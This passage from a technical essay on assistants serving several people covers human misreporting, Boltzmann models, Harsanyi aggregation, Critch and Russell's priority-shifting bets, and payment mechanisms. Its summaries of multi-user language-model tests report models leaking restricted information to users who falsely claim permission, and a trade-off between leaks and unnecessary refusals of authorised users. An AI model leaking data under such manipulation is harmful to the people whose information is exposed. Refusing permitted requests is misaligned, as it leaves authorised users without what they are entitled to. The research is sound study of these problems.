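Designers can also train an assistant on behaviour that people chose before they knew it would learn from them. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the chatbot Tay learned from people who knew there was a system to manipulate, rather than from ordinary chat logs. Using earlier behaviour protects less against manipulation once people know how their records affect the assistant.

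### Large and anonymous groups

One person has little influence on the outcome in a large group, but that doesn't by itself make her honest. Kawamura showed that people exaggerate more in larger groups when their statements have no direct consequences for them. They are more likely to be honest if their demonstrations also affect them directly.

We can see this by extending the example in which people divide a holiday between the mountains and the sea. Each of N people first spends a holiday alone and loses κ times the squared distance between the share of time she spends in the mountains and her ideal share. The assistant then takes these shares at face value and books their average for everyone. If the others' shares average 1/2 in expectation, her best share is further from 1/2 than her ideal by a factor of

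(κ + 1/N) / (κ + 1/N²),

ignoring the limits of the range:

| Group size | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.71 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.10 | 1.01 |

With 100 people, even a small personal stake keeps everyone close to honest, because a person who exaggerates spoils her own holiday and hardly changes the group's. With ten people and a small stake, exaggeration is slightly worse than with two.

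Many small distortions can add up, even without a personal stake. Suppose an assistant matches the average of 100 people's demonstrated routes. Thirty people want it to spend 15 steps on a certain kind of cell, and the other seventy want 5. If everyone is honest, the average is 8. If each of the thirty demonstrates 40 steps instead, the average rises to 15.5, close to the 15 they want, although each of them moves it by only 0.25. Distortions in the same direction don't cancel out in a large group the way independent random errors tend to.

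Anonymity can also give one person a large influence. Suppose 100 people each demonstrate 5 steps, and another person uses 50 accounts to demonstrate 40 steps each. The average rises from 5 to 16.7. In the case of Tay, Fickinger and colleagues distinguish extreme messages from extreme numbers of messages, and they mainly analyze the extreme messages. An assistant that can't tell which messages come from the same person also can't keep a separate belief about each person.

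### Choosing a model of the human

*AssistanceZero* tested how much the choice of human model matters when there is one human. In a version of the game Minecraft, the human sees a plan of a house and the assistant has to infer it from what she builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The researchers compared eight models of the human, of four kinds. Two kinds (named after the algorithms PPO and AlphaZero) learned to maximise the reward, PPO with some randomness that approximates Boltzmann-rationality. A third kind imitated recordings of people, and a fourth, piKL, combined imitation with planning. The table shows the most accurate version of each kind:

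| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions when they build alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions people took. The researchers used each model to train an assistant, then tested every assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best. With a simulated piKL human, the chosen assistant built 26 percent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. In a study with 16 participants, its average helpfulness rating was 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

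The imitation model also predicted people better with a memory of earlier steps. Without one, its error rose from 1.89 to 2.13. A model with memory can still be part of a POMDP, but the rule πᵢ then has to depend on the history as well as the current state.

Another weakness of Boltzmann models is that their predictions change when one option is listed as two equivalent ones. If we list the lake's north and south shores separately in the holiday example, the predicted probability that a flexible Ann chooses the mountains falls from 70.5 to 56 percent, although her options haven't changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem by treating actions with equivalent effects as one action.

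These results are good evidence that an assistant can use a fixed model of one person who shares its goal. They don't show how well this works when people disagree, because the recordings came from five people who wanted the assistant to understand them. A model fitted to a flexible Ann's honest reports would predict more honest reports, and would be wrong as soon as lying began to benefit her.

### Language models with several users

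Language models already serve groups, and recent tests show that they have trouble even when people don't misrepresent their preferences. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on three kinds of task: following instructions from users with different levels of authority, protecting restricted information, and scheduling meetings. The tasks had fixed rules and priorities, so the assistant didn't have to work out how to weigh people's interests. Other language models played the users in the last two tasks.

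Conflict between users made the models less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4 to 82.0 percent. Scheduling was the hardest task. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1 percent of cases, and success fell as groups grew from 2 to 20 people.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the scheduling task with the same participants and constraints, but with a single organiser who spoke for everyone. These are the success rates when people gave their availability at the start:

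| Model | Several people speak | One organiser speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 66.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9% | 90.3% |

The gains ranged from 15 to 32 percentage points across these tests and a version in which people revealed some constraints only when asked. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of separate people. Some of the gain may instead come from having only one simulated speaker who could make mistakes, since replacing the model that played the users lowered success by 3 to 28 points. Either way, we can't assume that a language model keeps the small, separate beliefs that are convenient in the POMDP. The interfaces in these tests put everyone's messages into a single user role and labeled each message with its speaker.

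In the information task, some users did lie, for example by claiming to have permission. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9, but it gave authorised users what they asked for only 60.4 percent of the time. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, found a similar trade-off in a 75-item test of agents that work for one person while talking to another whose interests may differ. Each of the two improvements they tried reduced either leaks or unnecessary refusals but increased the other.

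If Ann is flexible but claims to be rigid, her claim is harder to handle than a false claim of permission, which the assistant can check against a list of authorised users. Yang and colleagues did not test users who misstate their preferences to influence a compromise, so their scores don't measure how much a group would lose if one member did this.

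## Other conditions that restore a single-agent problem

One way to restore a single-agent problem is to assume that the humans have no strategies. The problem can also be reduced to a single planner's while the humans stay rational, if they know each other's wishes and choose the assistant's policy together, if payments make each of them care about the others, or if their payoffs are such that one function tracks everybody's incentives. Each condition restores some of the five premises of the one-human result and leaves the rest unchanged.

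### Known utilities and an agreed policy

Suppose Ann and Bob know each other's utilities and only have to agree on a policy for the assistant, which then acts alone. The assistant has no private type to learn, and neither human can depart from the plan because neither acts after agreeing to it. In the holiday example, the assistant could carry out the coordinator's plan, worth 3.6.

John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem describes the policies such a group should consider. It assumes that each person compares lotteries by expected utility, that the group's planner does the same, and that the planner adopts any preference everyone shares. The planner must then maximise a weighted sum of the people's utilities.

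We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with Ann's average payoff on one axis and Bob's on the other. Choosing between policies at random fills in the straight lines between the points, so the achievable region is convex. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's upper right edge, where some straight line touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. In the holiday example, the edge runs from (3, 0) through (2.4, 1.2) to (1.2, 2). The slopes of its two segments correspond to weighting Ann's utility 2 times and 2/3 times as much as Bob's, the same ratios at which the best plan changed earlier.

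The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, he reasoned that a risk-neutral person equally likely to become anyone in the group would weight everyone equally. But equal weights mean little without a common scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms that lead to the equal-range scale, where the range covers either the options on offer or every option that could conceivably be on offer. In the second case, adding the desert trip to the list would not change the ranking of the other trips, because the planner had already counted it.

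Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that people agree about probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, drop this assumption. Each person describes the assistant's task as a POMDP, using her own utility function and her own probabilities for what will happen and what the assistant will observe. The POMDPs need the same actions, observations and number of steps. We can then mix them into one:

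1. Before the first step, a hidden coin picks Ann with probability w₁ or Bob with probability w₂.
2. From then on, the world behaves as that person believes it does, and that person's utility scores the result.
3. The assistant never sees the coin.

A policy's value in the mixture is w₁ times the value Ann expects from it plus w₂ times the value Bob expects. Critch and Russell conclude that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for the mixture under some weights. If each person's POMDP has 100 states, the mixture has 200.

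Their statement needs a small correction because it allows a weight of zero. If Ann's weight is zero, always booking the sea is optimal, since Bob likes it as much as the lake. But the lake is better for Ann and no worse for Bob, so always booking the sea is not Pareto optimal. The equivalence holds if both weights are positive. It also holds with zero weights under the looser definition of Pareto optimality in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), where a policy fails only if another is better for both people.

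### Betting on the colour of a cake

In the mixture, everything the assistant observes is evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, Ann's share of the assistant's priority after some observations is proportional to w₁ times the probability she had given them, so priority shifts towards whoever predicted better.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with two people, here called Ann and Bob, and a cake of unknown colour. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Ann is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Ann then has 0.9 of the priority. Giving her the whole cake is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 3. So the assistant gives the cake to Ann if it is red and, by symmetry, to Bob if it is green. Each expects 27 from this bet, rather than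 the 20 they would get from an even split.

Fixed weights can't produce this policy. If Ann's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the assistant always halves the cake, and outside that range it always gives one person everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the assistant is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to one person, but the other person still can't expect more than 20.

Priorities can shift a lot over time. Suppose Ann thinks each day will be sunny with probability 0.8 and Bob thinks 0.5. After two sunny days, her utility counts 1.6² = 2.56 times as much as his, which is enough to move the trip from the lake to the mountains if Ann is flexible. After ten sunny days, it counts about 110 times as much.

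The gain from such a bet is open to dispute. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces a total of 30 and the even split produces 40. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is desirable because tastes can't be wrong, while trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They count an option as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. The cake bet fails this test, because Ann needs red to have a probability above 2/3 and Bob needs it to be below 1/3. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, also objects to treating agreement as binding when people agree for conflicting reasons.

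A planner with a single set of probabilities cannot always respect every unanimous preference without completely ignoring somebody. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) proves that, for a broad class of preferences, this is impossible if people differ even slightly in which probability distribution they find most plausible. Critch and Russell's assistant avoids the problem by judging Ann's utility with Ann's probabilities and Bob's with Bob's. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* instead requires the planner to respect unanimity only in choices that involve identical beliefs. The planner can then use one averaged belief and one weighted utility. With equal weights, it would give red a probability of 0.5, value the bet at 15 for each person, and halve the cake instead. An assistant should accept the bet if it is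 meant to do what its users would agree to, but it has good reason to refuse if it is meant to make them better off.

Neither approach includes a way to find out what people want or believe. Critch and Russell take the utilities as given and assume that the priors are common knowledge. If the assistant had to ask, Ann could gain by hiding her confidence. If she claims to find red and green equally likely and Bob is honest, their priorities after a red cake are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. After a green cake the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, so the assistant halves the cake, because that is worth 1.4 × 20 = 28 and giving it all to Bob is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. Ann now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than he would get from an even split.

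Critch and Russell also leave for future work the case where the humans keep some active control after the assistant starts. Humans normally have this control in an assistance game, and someone who has lost most of her priority may no longer want to cooperate.

### Paying people to care about each other

Payments restore premise 1, the shared payoff. Suppose each person's payoff is the value of the trip plus any money she receives, and someone pays Ann an amount equal to Bob's utility. Ann's payoff is then the sum of both utilities, and we saw earlier that this makes both of her types honest. If every human is paid the others' utilities this way, they all have the same payoff as the assistant. The coordinator's POMDP then gives a plan that nobody gains by deviating from.

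*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2007) calls this the "Team Mechanism" and shows that it works over many periods, including when people take private actions as well as reporting private information. But it is expensive, because with N humans the payments add up to N − 1 times the group's welfare.

We can reduce the cost by subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on Ann's own message, since this leaves her incentives unchanged. Here are three versions for the holiday example:

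- **Team payment:** an outsider pays Ann Bob's utility.
- **Pivot payment:** Ann pays Bob whatever her presence costs him. Without her he would get 2, so she pays 2 if they go to the mountains and nothing if they go to the lake.
- **Balanced payment:** Bob and Ann settle the change in his expected utility that her message causes. Before she speaks, he expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If she says "flexible", he pays her 0.8, and if she says "rigid", she pays him 1.2.

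| Payment | Flexible Ann: truth, lie | Rigid Ann: truth, lie | Ann's average | Bob's average | Outsider's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pivot | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Balanced | 2.8, 1.8 | 1.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

In every row, both types of Ann do better by 1 if they are honest, and the group's welfare, net of outside money, is 3.6. With the pivot payment, Bob and both types of Ann do at least as well as when the assistant books the lake without asking. With the balanced payment, Bob would prefer the lake, where he gets 2, so he might refuse to take part.

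The pivot payment can go to Bob only because everyone knows his utilities. If he had to report them, he could claim to value the sea and the lake at 2.5 each. A rigid Ann would still get the mountains, but she would owe him 2.5 instead of 2. The general version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, avoids this by not passing each person's payment on to the others. If Bob also reports, he pays 1 when Ann is flexible, because his presence lowers her utility from 3 to 2. Together they pay an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. If that money leaves the group, they keep 2.2 on average, less than the 3.2 they would get if the assistant always booked the lake.

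*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends pivot payments to people who receive private information over time. At each step, each person pays an amount equal to the loss she imposes on the others, now and later, so she keeps exactly what she adds to the group's welfare. Reporting honestly is then best for her after every history if the others are honest, and everyone is willing to keep participating. Suppose an assistant handles one task at a time for three people, whose tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4, and each step of delay multiplies a task's value by 0.9. The assistant handles the most valuable task first, which delays the other two by one step, so the first person pays 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.96. The second pays 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for delaying the third, who pays nothing.

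In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, the planner collects a surplus, but in other settings pivot payments can leave the planner with a deficit. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) gives the example of a seller and a buyer. If the good is worth 2 to the seller and 5 to the buyer, the planner has to pay the seller 5, the full benefit that her presence brings the buyer. The buyer pays only the 2 that the seller gives up, so the planner loses 3 on the trade.

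Balancing the budget over several periods is harder than in one. The standard one-period method pays each person for the effect her report has on the others, averaged over their possible types. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, traces this method to Arrow and to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. Athey and Segal show how it fails once people learn about each other. In their example, a buyer learns from a first trade how productive the seller is and then reports how much she values a second trade. Her payment covers the costs of an average seller. If the seller's productivity is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, a buyer who values each unit at 1 does best to report 1.2, because she doesn't pay the full cost of the extra trade.

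Their solution generalises the balanced payment in the table. After each report, the reporter receives a payment equal to the change in the others' expected future utility, given all reports so far. If she is honest, these changes average zero, as they do for Ann, where 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0. The others can therefore fund the payments without being able to influence how much they expect to pay.

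All these schemes require money that is worth the same to everyone. Measuring utility in money provides a common scale, which choices can't, but it brings back the bias towards richer people. Athey and Segal's balanced scheme also requires that each person's private information be independent of everyone else's and not affect anyone else's payoff. Their guarantee that patient people will keep taking part holds only if private information doesn't persist too strongly, so it doesn't apply to an assistance game, where a human's type never changes.

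### When one function tracks everyone's incentives

Some games need no payments to restore a single-agent problem. In a potential game, a single function Φ of the joint policy changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. A joint policy that maximizes Φ is a Nash equilibrium, because any change that raised one player's own payoff would also raise Φ. We can therefore look for an equilibrium as if every player received Φ.

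Suppose Ann and Bob can each spend an evening preparing for their trip. The trip becomes better by 6 for each of them if one person prepares and by 9 if both do. The evening costs Ann 2 and Bob 4. The potential is the shared benefit, counted once, minus both people's costs:

| Who prepares | Ann | Bob | Sum | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann | 4 | 6 | 10 | **4** |
| Bob | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
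| Both | 7 | 5 | **12** | 3 |

If Bob joins Ann, his payoff falls from 6 to 5 and Φ falls from 4 to 3. Any other change by one player also shifts that player's payoff and Φ by the same amount. Φ is highest when Ann prepares alone, which is an equilibrium, but the sum of payoffs is highest when both prepare. Φ includes the benefit of Bob's work only once, although both people enjoy it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest when both players defect, which gives the lowest total payoff. Maximizing Φ therefore finds an equilibrium but can lower the total payoff.

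Conflicts over a single shared outcome seldom have a potential, because one player's change can reverse what another wants to do. The original holiday example shows this in four steps. Start with Ann always saying "rigid" and an assistant that trusts her:

1. The assistant switches to booking the lake after "rigid" and the mountains after "flexible". The sum rises from 3 to 3.2.
2. Ann switches to always saying "flexible". Her payoff rises from 1.2 to 3.
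3. The assistant switches back to booking the lake after "flexible" and the mountains after "rigid". The sum rises from 3 to 3.2.
4. Ann switches back to always saying "rigid". Her payoff rises from 1.2 to 3.

They are now back where they started. Φ would have had to rise at every step and still return to its original value, so no potential exists.

There are exceptions. In the example where Ann and Bob divide a holiday between the mountains and the sea, suppose they know each other's ideals and the assistant books the average of their reports r_A and r_B. With quadratic losses, this game has the potential

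Φ = θ_A r_A + θ_B r_B − (r_A + r_B)² / 4.

If Ann's ideal is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.5, Φ is highest when Ann reports 1 and Bob reports 0. Both exaggerate as much as they can, and the assistant books 0.5 instead of the best compromise, 0.6.

Games with many steps need a further condition. Garrido-Merchán lists two kinds of reward that usually suffice: a common reward, and a common reward plus a private term that depends on the state and the player's own action. But the second is not enough if other players can change the state. The state could record both players' first moves, and the private terms could reward one player for matching and the other for differing, as in the earlier two-coin game, which has no potential. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that each player's state evolves separately from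 the others' states and actions. A potential at every step then implies one for the whole game. This result doesn't cover Ann, Bob and their assistant, because they usually act on the same state.

### What each condition restores

| Condition | Premise it restores | What it demands | Whose POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans follow fixed, noisy rules | 5, because nobody responds to the plan | An accurate model of each person | The assistant's alone |
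| Known utilities and an agreed policy | 5, because only the assistant acts; premise 2 no longer matters, and the mixture replaces premise 4 | Utilities and priors that everyone knows, and agreed weights | The assistant's alone |
| Payments | 1, and through it 5 | Money, a common scale, and often outside funds or a surplus that leaves the group | The whole group's |
| A potential | 5, with Φ in place of the shared payoff in premise 1 | Payoffs of a special form, and possibly lower welfare | The whole group's |

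Humans who share one payoff already satisfy premise 1. An assistant that commits to a rule can do better than one that doesn't, and equilibria are easier to find when beliefs don't depend on strategies, but neither condition reduces the game to a POMDP.

A POMDP for the assistant alone has far fewer actions to search. But only the group's POMDP can plan for humans who teach, because it also chooses the humans' actions.

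Payments don't restore premise 4. Paying Ann and Bob each an amount equal to the other's utility gives them the same score for every outcome, but they can still rank the plans differently if their priors differ.
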